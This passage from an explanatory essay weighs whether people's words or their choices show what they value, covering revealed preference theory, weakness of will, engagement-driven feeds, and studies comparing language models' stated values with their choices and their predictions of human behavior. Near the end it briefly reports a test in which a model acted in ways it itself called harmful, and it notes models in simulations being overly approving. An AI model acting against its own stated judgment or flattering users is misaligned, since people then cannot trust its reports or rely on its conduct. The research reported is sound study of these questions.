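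| Town | People who post | People who donate | Posters who donate | Non-posters who donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 20 | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Burton | 50 | 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Carlow | 80 | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Across the towns, the correlation between posting and donating is 1. Within each town it is 0, because people who post are no more likely to donate than neighbors who don't. Perhaps Carlow has an active church that encourages people to do both.

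When all 300 people are pooled across towns, 62% of posters donate, compared with 38% of the others, a correlation of .24. This would help someone predict who donates without knowing where people live. But the correlation comes entirely from differences between towns, so reading her neighbors' posts would not help a fundraiser in Ashby predict which of them donate.

Group trends can also mislead when the meaning of a post changes. In June 2020, a count of tweets about racial justice would have suggested that concern was growing quickly. Angeli and Lowe's results imply that, at the same time, such a tweet was a weaker predictor of how its writer treated people.

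### The missing test

To test whether text predicts behavior better than a questionnaire does, researchers need both measures for the same people and data on their behavior from another source. The table shows which studies had each of these.

| Study | Text and behavior from the same individuals | Values questionnaire | Behavior recorded outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues, essays | Yes | Yes | No |
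| Boyd and colleagues, Facebook | Yes | Yes, for 1,260 users | No |
| Angeli and Lowe, emails | Yes | No | Yes |
| Angeli and Lowe, donations | Yes | No, one question about the NAACP | Yes |
| Bardi, Calogero and Mullen | No | No | Yes |
| Mooijman and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

A health study comes close to the right design, although it did not measure values. In *AI-based analysis of social media language predicts addiction treatment dropout at 90 days*, Curtis, Giorgi and Ungar (2023) analyzed the Facebook posts of 269 people starting outpatient treatment. They also gave the patients a questionnaire about their addiction and tracked how their treatment went. According to *Hot Off the Press* (2023), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, nearly 80% of patients with low risk scores were still in treatment after 90 days, compared with 20% of those with high scores. The scores combined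 posts with clinical data, so these percentages do not show how much the posts contributed.

A similar study of values could recruit several thousand people who post regularly. They would share their past posts, complete Schwartz's questionnaire, and let the researchers collect records of what they do over the following year. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest linking text to records such as online purchases, locations and attendance at events. *Consuming Values* (2026) trained a program on purchases from more than 30 million payment cards belonging to donors. The program predicts whether a cardholder shares a company's position on social issues, but the study had no posts to compare with the purchases.

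The researchers would have to choose the acts in advance and include some that nobody else sees, since public acts and public posts may both be for show. They would also need to remove posts that mention the acts. If Anna writes "Just gave blood again!", a program can predict her next donation from her last one without learning anything about her values.

Researchers would then build their prediction formulas on some of the people and test them on the rest. Otherwise, the method with more predictors would have an unfair advantage, and text-analysis programs can use thousands.

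Researchers could fairly compare four formulas on the people held back for testing. The first would use only age, gender, education and past behavior. The second would add the questionnaire, the third would add the posts instead, and the fourth would add both. Suppose the first formula explains 10% of the variance in a year's charitable giving, and adding either the questionnaire or the posts raises this to 13%. If adding both raises it to 16%, the questionnaire and the posts each contain useful information that the other lacks. If adding both leaves it at 13%, posts could replace the questionnaire at lower cost but would not predict giving any better. A fifth formula with questions about specific attitudes, such as views on charities, would show whether any advantage of text comes from the fact that it is more specific.

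Such a study would have to be large. Suppose questionnaire scores correlate .20 with a behavior, scores from posts correlate .25 with it, and the two sets of scores correlate .20 with each other. Researchers would need about 5,000 people in the test group alone for an 80% chance of detecting the .05 difference. With the 1,260 Facebook users Boyd and colleagues surveyed, they could reliably detect only a difference of about .10 or more.

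## When words and choices disagree, which shows what a person values?

Even if a study predicted everyone's behavior correctly, it would not settle what people value. Suppose Anna keeps telling a friend that she wants to give up meat, but she has bought a burger every Friday for two years. Her purchases predict what she will eat next Friday better than her words do. Some economists would say the purchases also show what she really prefers, while others would say that she cares about animals and keeps failing to act on it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to give Anna what she values, such as a friend choosing a restaurant for her birthday.

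### The case for choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to free economics from utility, the satisfaction people supposedly get from what they buy, because nobody could measure it. He tried to derive the same predictions about demand from observable purchases alone (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Older theories predicted people's choices from their preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices instead, and that a ranking of preferences is only a formal way of describing them.

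If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson's consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she must not later buy the other basket when she could still afford the first. Suppose Anna spends $20 a month on eggs and coffee. Basket A has four boxes of eggs and two coffees, and basket B has two boxes of eggs and four coffees.

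| Month | Eggs, per box | Coffee, per cup | Cost of A | Cost of B | Anna buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $4 | $2 | $20 | $16 | A |
| April | $6 | $2 | $28 | $20 | B |
| May | $2 | $4 | $16 | $20 | B |

In March Anna bought A when she could have bought B. Buying B in April is consistent with this, because she could no longer afford A. Buying B in May is inconsistent, because A was cheaper and she could have bought it instead. She may have made a mistake, her tastes may have changed, or her mother may have come to stay and drunk the coffee. The condition assumes that preferences stay the same from month to month.

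In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices. If a person's choices reveal that she prefers A to B and B to C, they must not also reveal that she prefers C to A. He showed that a shopper who meets this stronger condition behaves as if she were maximizing some utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a limited list of purchases. Economists use these functions to predict what people will buy in situations nobody has observed yet. But consistent choices are not necessarily good for the person who makes them, since someone who drinks too much every night can still meet the condition.

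The other argument for choices is the traditional view, described in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), that behavior has real consequences while what people say about themselves is usually "cheap talk". The evidence on hypothetical bias gives economists some reason for this suspicion, because people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do.

Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers care about the welfare of hens. In an interview, all 50 say they care, but so do 40 of the others. Free-range eggs cost $2 extra, and 30 of the shoppers who care buy them, along with 5 of the others, who like the taste.

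| What the shopper does | Shoppers | Of these, number who care | Share who care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she cares | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Does not say she cares | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Pays the extra $2 | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| Does not pay it | 65 | 20 | 31% |

Paying is much better evidence that a shopper cares than saying so. But failing to pay is weak evidence that a shopper doesn't care, because many who care are short of money or in a hurry. By the logic of Campbell's thresholds, a hard act identifies the people with the strongest attitudes, while an easy act is most informative about the people who won't do even that. Anyone who counts only hard acts as evidence will therefore underestimate how many people hold a value, especially among the poor.

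### What a choice leaves out

An observer can't infer what someone wants from what she chose without also knowing what she believed. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Her choice doesn't show that she likes wasabi, and an observer who concluded that it did would wrongly expect her to choose it again.

Even when people know exactly what they are choosing, they may be following a rule instead of their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Suppose each wants to go home as soon as possible, but both stay silent because they believe that one should not betray a partner. An observer who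 looks only at their choices would wrongly conclude that each cares more about the other's sentence than about his own.

Sen later showed that polite choices can also violate the consistency condition. A dinner guest who would like an apple takes nothing when only one is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. Under the condition, adding a second apple should not lead the guest to choose an apple over nothing. Treating "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" as different goods restores consistency. But an observer needs some idea of what the guest cares about to know that this difference matters and the color of the bowl does not, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the guest.

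Hédoin writes in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that modern followers of Samuelson consider Sen's arguments harmless. One defense of the theory, which Beck discusses at length, is that economists use "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern of choices, not for anything in the mind. An economist can then tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning a feeling, and use the word differently at work. Beck objects that economists also use preferences to explain choices. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it.

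This defense weakens the idea of a preference too much for it to show what people value. If Anna's preference for burgers is only a summary of her Friday choices, it can't conflict with her concern for animals or show that the concern is insincere.

### When choices are likely to mislead

Beshears and colleagues accept that choices often show what people want, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, meaning a person's actual interests, and describe conditions that make the two likely to differ. Most of their examples concern saving for retirement.

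Choices can depend heavily on which option is the default. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were enrolled. Employees had the same options under both systems, so enrollment is a poor measure of how much they valued a secure old age.

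Complexity also discourages participation. Participation is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds in a plan, while a simplified enrollment form at two companies raised it by 10 to 22 points. Limited experience leads people to make choices they later stop making. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and a change in preferences is unlikely to explain the difference. Marketing can lead people to buy a worse version of the same product. Some funds that track the same list of American shares charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in service do not explain the gap.

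A choice is therefore better evidence of what someone values when they made it actively, understood the options, had made similar choices before and weren't responding to a sales pitch. Anna's choices to eat burgers meet most of these conditions. She has eaten about a hundred, and she knows where they come from. If these choices don't reflect her values, the reason must be something else.

### Weakness of will

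Beshears and colleagues also consider choices between now and later, which may fit Anna better. Suppose cooking lentils on Friday takes 4 units of effort that evening and gives her 6 units of satisfaction the next day, and suppose she counts anything that isn't happening right now at half its value. When she plans Friday's dinner on Sunday, she halves both the effort and the satisfaction, so cooking looks worthwhile (−2 + 3 = 1). On Friday evening the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the satisfaction is still halved (−4 + 3 = −1), so she gets a burger.

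If Anna could order and pay for Friday's dinner on Sunday, she would choose the lentils, which contradicts the choice she makes on Friday. An economist who trusts only choices still has to decide which day's choice to trust, and can't decide that from the choices alone.

Philosophers call it weakness of will when people act against their own judgment of what would be best. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 account describes such conflicts using two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on her desire to stay clean. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university course page, explains that when she takes the drug,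 the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to be moved by. Her behavior at that moment looks the same as that of Frankfurt's "wanton" addict, who has the same craving and takes the drug too, but doesn't care which of her desires she acts on.

A person's choices may not show what they value over a longer period. Beshears and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the past year, stopping for at least a day. Trying to quit takes effort, so these attempts support what the smokers say. Similarly, if Anna has paid for a vegetarian cooking course, her friend has more reason to believe her than if she has only talked about it.

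The second-order desire may not always be the person's real value. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned that helping a man escape from slavery is a sin. He feels guilty for not turning in his friend Jim, and he thinks a better boy would do it. If asked about his values, Huck might have repeated what his town had taught him. Most readers think that his loyalty to Jim shows more of what he cares about, and that his considered opinion of himself is mistaken.

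### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine the same conflict on social media. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behavior will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

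In their model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that her reflective self still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v to her on average. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On an average visit,

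items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items she wants to see, and the part with p covers the extra ones she sees because she can't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each item she wants leaves her 1 better off and each extra item leaves her 1 worse off.

| Feed | p | q | Items she wants | Extra items | Total viewed | Net benefit |
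|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | .80 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | .875 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | .75 | .80 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | .80 | .80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both the more interesting feed and the one that is harder to put down raise her use from five items to eight, but the first raises her benefit from 5 to 8 and the second lowers it to 2. A platform that records only how much she views cannot tell these cases apart, so a platform trying to make her happy may make her miserable by mistake. If p rose to .90, a visit would last 14 items and leave her 4 worse off than not visiting. Her reflective self, which decides whether to visit, would then keep her away, and the platform would see her use drop to zero after climbing steadily.

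Use can rise while benefit falls for reasons other than what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, the pull of one more item. For example, a series of long instructional videos can keep people watching simply because it takes longer to teach them what they came to learn. An appealing item also isn't always bad, since the reflective self may enjoy what tempts the impulsive self.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the reflective self's benefit counts, which their model can't prove. Within the model, though, some choices are more informative than others, because the reflective self decides to open the app but may not decide to view the ninth item. The platform could learn something from how many people come back, and from asking them how much time they want to spend there and comparing their answers with their actual use.

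### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. At the time, Twitter chose what to show people largely by predicting what they would reply to, share or linger over. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

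The table shows how the tweets Twitter picked differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
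| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter selected for them very slightly better than the latest tweets. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the latest political ones, and the selected ones were considerably angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it selected tweets this way. People's use of Twitter therefore suggested a different preference from their opinion of its political tweets.

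The researchers measured which tweets Twitter's ranking selected, not which ones participants would have clicked on, so the study does not quite compare what people said with what the same people did. It also does not show that most users hated what they saw, because the difference in what people wanted was small.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline out of the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. It also contained less partisan content, but nearly all of that drop came from including fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as many attacks on their opponents as in Twitter's selection, and the new timeline did not significantly change how they felt about either side.

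The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. People might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, people saw much less hostility without seeing more tweets from their own side.

An earlier study on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by what people said they wanted showed them less from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that the preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If they are right, we can't safely assume that people's impulses are bad and their considered wishes are good, because someone can want, on reflection, to read only people she agrees with.

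### Behavior alone cannot separate goals from errors

Each attempt to correct for misleading choices has relied on an assumption about which choices are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of observed behavior is enough to determine which choices are mistakes. They wrote about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

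One model divides a person into goals, which give each option a value, and a planner, which turns those goals into acts and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the acts. Here are three explanations of Anna's choice between a burger and a salad.

| Value of the burger | Value of the salad | How Anna chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Burger |
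| −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Burger |
| 0 | 0 | Always takes a burger, whatever her goals | Burger |

The top two rows have opposite goals and opposite ways of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. Watching Anna for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Reversing all her goals along with her whole way of choosing would still fit that behavior. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, it is at least half as damaging as the worst possible policy under some set of goals that fits everything she has done.

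When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the goals and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than any explanation in the table, because it has to specify how much Anna cares about animals, how tired she gets by Friday and how strongly tiredness affects her.

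This last step is a conjecture, which they support with arguments about how complicated human biases are. They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the computer language, so the result holds only for languages they consider reasonable. But the basic point doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. The three explanations fit Anna's behavior equally well, so we need something other than her behavior to choose between them.

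### Can speech settle it?

We assume that other people are roughly competent, so nobody believes Anna always picks the worst option, and we can rule out the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they think people must share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational. They claim only that these assumptions don't come from observation. Revealed preference theory relies on a particularly strong one, that people's choices contain no mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues make another when they side with the reflective self.

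Assuming rough competence doesn't rule out the explanations that people argue about. Anna may not care much about animals and eat what she likes, or she may care but give in when she is tired. Suppose her friend finds these equally likely, and that either would make Anna eat a burger on 80% of Fridays. Seeing her eat another one then gives the friend no reason to favor either explanation, because it was equally likely under both.

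Now suppose the friend asks Anna in private the next morning whether she wishes she had eaten something else. There is an 80% chance that she says yes if she cares about animals, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she says yes, her friend should be 80% sure that she cares. Her answer required no sacrifice, but here it is better evidence of what she values than her eating a hundred burgers.

But the calculation depends on the 80% and the 20%, which are assumptions about how honest Anna is and how well she knows herself. Speaking is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. An observer who thought Anna always said the opposite of what she meant would draw the opposite conclusion from the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. People may also name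 a value to justify what they have already done.

This makes speech fallible, but still useful. We rely every day on the assumption that people usually mean what they say to a friend, which is much weaker than assuming that they never make mistakes. Beshears and colleagues point out that people act for show as well as talk for show, and that one can ask questions when there is no choice to observe, such as four hours before dinner. Asking people how sure they are of their choices may also help identify the choices that reveal least about what they want. Buyers of cheap index funds were more confident that they had chosen well than buyers of expensive ones.

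### Two measures of different things

Perhaps Anna's purchases and statements show different things about her, and neither shows her true value. Her purchases show what she tends to do on a Friday evening when she is hungry, the burger place is close and nobody has cooked. Her statements show which goals she endorses and what she will feel bad about afterward. A restaurant owner deciding how much beef to order needs to know about her habits, while someone who has promised to help her change her diet needs to know about her goals and regrets.

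This view fits the definition of a value as a goal. Anna can have a goal without always acting on it, so eating a burger doesn't show that she doesn't care about animals. Saying that she cares isn't enough to show that she does, either. If she never gave up anything for animals, never tried to, and never minded failing, it would be hard to say what her concern for them consisted of.

Critics can reply that this avoids the question. If Anna has one set of values, and her words and choices are both imperfect measures of it, at least one of them is wrong whenever they conflict. One way to test this is to remove known sources of error and see whether the two measures move closer together. They seem to for retirement saving. When employers required new employees to choose, with no default, enrollment was between the levels under opt-in and automatic enrollment, and slightly closer to the automatic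 level. At another company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. Both results suggest that low enrollment under the opt-in system mostly reflected inertia.

In other cases, people may have no single fixed value to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for wine and chocolate. If an irrelevant number can change what people will pay, their purchases don't reveal a fixed value, and neither do answers that depend on the order of the questions.

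Beshears and colleagues conclude that governments and employers can act on what people want when several ways of measuring it agree, for example by setting a default that anyone may refuse, but should let people choose without intervening when the measures conflict.

Letting people choose is not entirely neutral, though. If Anna's friend books a place that serves both burgers and lentils, Anna will decide on Friday night, when she is hungry. If the friend asks her on Sunday where she wants to go, she will probably name the vegetarian restaurant. Both choices are her own, but the friend largely determines which one she makes by picking the day to ask.

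## Do language models learn what people do or what people say?

Anna's friend can ask her where she wants to eat and also see what she orders, but a language model learns about people mostly from text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers, to turn it into a useful assistant.

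Diaries, court records and restaurant reviews describe what people do as well as what they value, so a model trained on such text could learn how people behave, or at least the behavior they choose to write about.

Researchers have tested whether models can predict human behavior and, separately, whether models act on the values they state. The results suggest that models learn a good deal about behavior from text, but that post-training often makes them worse at predicting it. Training on records of actual choices improves their predictions.

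### Predicting an experiment and acting it out

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 classic social science experiments. One of these found that people contribute more to a common fund when they can punish those who contribute little. The researchers described each experiment to a model and asked which direction the effect would go. They also had copies of the model play the participants. The copies received the ages, education levels and personality scores of real survey respondents, saw only what a participant would have seen, and usually acted over several rounds.

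A model's score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing would score about 0. The table shows the results for the best model, GLM-5.3.

| Task | Right direction | No effect | Wrong direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the result | 92% | 1% | 7% | .85 |
| Acting it out | 66% | 13% | 21% | .45 |

All eight models were better at predicting the results than at acting them out. In one experiment, readers vote on an online comment that starts with a score of 0 or +1. People give more upvotes to a comment that starts at +1, and the model predicted this. But when it played 12 readers in turn, every one upvoted the comment, even when it started at −1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them too approving, although they didn't test this.

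An invented example in the paper shows how a model can match people's beliefs perfectly and still get their behavior wrong. Suppose people cooperate if and only if they believe cooperation is worthwhile. A policy that raises the share who believe this from 25% to 75% then raises cooperation by 50 percentage points. A model that matches these beliefs but always cooperates would show no change in cooperation.

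The simulations were detailed enough to produce the right results, since a set of simple rules that GLM-5.3 wrote with full information about how they worked scored .85. Reminding the model of its own prediction before it acted raised its score only from .45 to .52, which could be chance. Rewording the instruction to play a participant had a larger effect, with scores ranging from .22 to .59. That range is almost as large as the difference between predicting and acting, so the .45 partly reflects how the researchers phrased the task.

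For each experiment, the human benchmark was the direction of the effect in one published study. Because these studies are famous, their results may be in a model's training data, and its predictions may partly reflect memorization. The prediction scores could therefore overstate how well models would predict behavior in new situations.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a larger comparison by Cui and colleagues, covering 156 experiments. Simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. They also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 new experiments, and half of them would show a real effect in people. At these rates, the simulations would report about 40 of the real effects and about 42 that don't exist, so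 a positive result would be useless for deciding which experiments to run. (Both rates are the highest for any model, and some of the effects that people did not show may be real but too small for the original samples to detect.)

Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for exploring ideas, but for testing a hypothesis they recommend correcting the model's predictions with human data. In the simplest version, researchers collect data from a small group of people, measure how far off the model is for that group, and shift its other predictions by the same amount. The result depends on which human data they use. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of employers would consider a white applicant with a drug conviction. That is 2 points below the share of Milwaukee employers who said on the telephone that they would (62%), but 43 points above the share of them who called such an applicant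 back (17%).

Simulations also seem to work better in simple settings. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) found that a full description of the experiment was enough for four models to react to prices much as people do. In games where players had to work out what others knew, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

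### Blame without consequences

Models can also agree with people's moral judgments but make different decisions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, making 19 versions in total. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

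| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the harmful behavior? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of that behavior? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gave the kidney to the other patient | 68% | 9% with reasoning, 25% without |

Most of the models chose to decide at random in nearly every run. Their judgments of responsibility were almost identical to people's, so someone who had checked only those judgments would have badly mispredicted these decisions.

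People also held patients who could not have known the risks about as responsible as other patients, while the models held them much less responsible. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the models' answers are closer to the principle of informed consent in medical ethics. The models may have learned from people who write about medical ethics, whose views could differ from the average survey respondent's.

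This study doesn't show that models understand what people say but not what they do, because the human choices it compares them with were also hypothetical. People allocating real kidneys on a transplant committee might decide differently. The models also said it would be unfair to decide by past behavior, and most of them then avoided doing so, which means they weren't contradicting themselves. Hosseini and colleagues make the same point and distinguish their finding from a gap between values and actions.

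### What records of choices add

Some researchers have trained models directly on human choices. They turn each experiment into a transcript, which might record that a person chose the risky option and lost 11 points, and the model learns to predict the choices. The transcripts include the options people turned down, which other text usually leaves out, and many routine choices that people are unlikely to write about.

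Centaur, a model of this kind, learned from many experiments, but its data did not track the same people across different kinds of task. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each complete up to six of 12 tasks, which involved learning from rewards, weighing risk or delay, sorting or estimating things, and sharing money with others. Participants earned £5 plus a performance bonus. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another, then tested it on people who were not in its training data.

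The measure of accuracy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. The table converts this average back into a typical probability, so .790 becomes e^(−.790), or 45.4%.

| Type of task | No earlier choices | Another person's earlier choices | The person's own earlier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 44.5% | 45.0% | 46.1% |
| Risk and delay | 41.1% | 42.4% | 45.4% |
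| Sorting and estimating | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| Sharing and cooperating | 32.5% | 32.7% | 34.5% |

A person's own record improved the predictions for every type of task. Another person's record serves as a control, because it gives the model just as much information about how the tasks work. Most of the improvement on risk and delay tasks came from having the right person's record, but very little of the improvement on sorting and estimating tasks did.

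All of these improvements are small, and they shrink further on unfamiliar tasks. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the training data, their model still usually predicted it better than their version of Centaur did (nine of 12 tasks), but mostly by very little.

Describing a person in words seems to help even less. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models facts about each participant, such as age, gender, education and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions of that person's responses ranged from −.02 to .02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. This comparison of words with choices is unfair, however, because Asano and colleagues had trained their model to use earlier choices. An ordinary model given the same choices without this training improved on two types of task and got worse on the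 other two.

The human benchmark here is better than in the kidney study because people made real choices that affected their pay, but they made those choices in short online games. Nobody knows whether the same method would predict who visits a parent in the hospital, or whether a person's posts would predict choices in the games just as well.

### Asking a model what it values, then giving it a choice

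Researchers usually measure a model's stated preferences with general questions and its revealed preferences with specific situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several situations to apply it to, and asked each general question in ten wordings. If a model supports a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half of the situations, its preference has shifted by .40. The average shift was .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

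In one example, GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then steered a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. The second choice looks inconsistent with the general answer only if that answer meant that only the number of deaths matters, which was not stated in the question.

Other pairs of questions match even less well. In one pair, the general question is whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The model answered yes. When told that it was Peter, it chose the very attractive woman over the one who earned more, but when told that it was Kate, it chose the man who earned more. The general question is about other people, so the answer for Kate doesn't contradict a stated preference. It does suggest a gender stereotype, which the model left out of its explanation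 that Kate would look for compatibility and stability.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 people. Both groups filled out a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and answered questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each standing for a different one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers counted how often each model or person chose each value and compared these counts with the questionnaire scores.

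Across the ten values, the correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often it was chosen was .32 for models and .41 for people. These correlations don't show whether people who care more about a value, such as tradition, choose it more often than others do. With only ten values, the difference between .32 and .41 means very little.

The options may explain part of the mismatch. Two language models wrote them, and some are better advice than others. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house. She could suggest a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, or remind him of the family traditions they had both promised to uphold. Someone who cares deeply about tradition could still sensibly choose the meeting. Options that appeal to almost everyone would also help explain why the models' average choices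 correlated .99 with people's, even though individual people differed a lot.

### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends on which answers the model may give. The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To find stated preferences, they had each model compare two values at a time and ranked the values by how often they won. To find revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas and ranked the values by which actions won. In some tests, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends." The researchers then measured how well the two rankings matched.

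| Could decline to rank two values | Could decline in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Very different across models, about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Generally higher, about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which can raise the correlation. Suppose a model has a firm preference in only 40 of the 120 possible pairs of values. If it has to choose in all 120, the other 80 choices are close to arbitrary and add noise to its ranking. If it can give a neutral answer for those pairs, they no longer affect the ranking.

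Leaving out neutral answers to the dilemmas can have the opposite effect. If a model gives neutral answers to 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 choices are left to rank 16 values, and much of the order is due to chance. A correlation near zero may then mean that the model has too few clear preferences to rank, or that "it depends" is the right answer to most of the dilemmas, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values. Gu and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left it out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of their general questions.

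Forcing people to answer may also inflate the measured gap between their stated values and their behavior. Schwartz's portraits don't offer "it depends" as an answer. Someone who has never thought about tradition still has to say how much a traditional person is like them, so a later choice that doesn't match this answer is little evidence of hypocrisy. Kraus's finding that attitudes predict behavior better when people are certain of them supports this explanation. A survey that let people skip such questions would probably find a closer match between values and behavior, but only for the values people had firm views on.

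People often have to choose in everyday life even when a questionnaire would let them decline. Anna, for example, has to eat something on Friday. Her situation is therefore probably closest to the version in which models could decline to rank values but had to choose in the dilemmas. Researchers would need to test people in the same three ways to find out how much of the gap between people's stated values and their actions comes from forced answers.

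In all three studies, the choices are answers to written questions. The model picks A or B, and its choice has no consequences. The closest human equivalent is the Cambridge group who only read about the electric shocks, and their answers did not predict well what people did with real money. Models that can use software offer a better test. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had acted during a test in ways that it often called harmful when asked separately.

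### Copied from people or added in post-training?

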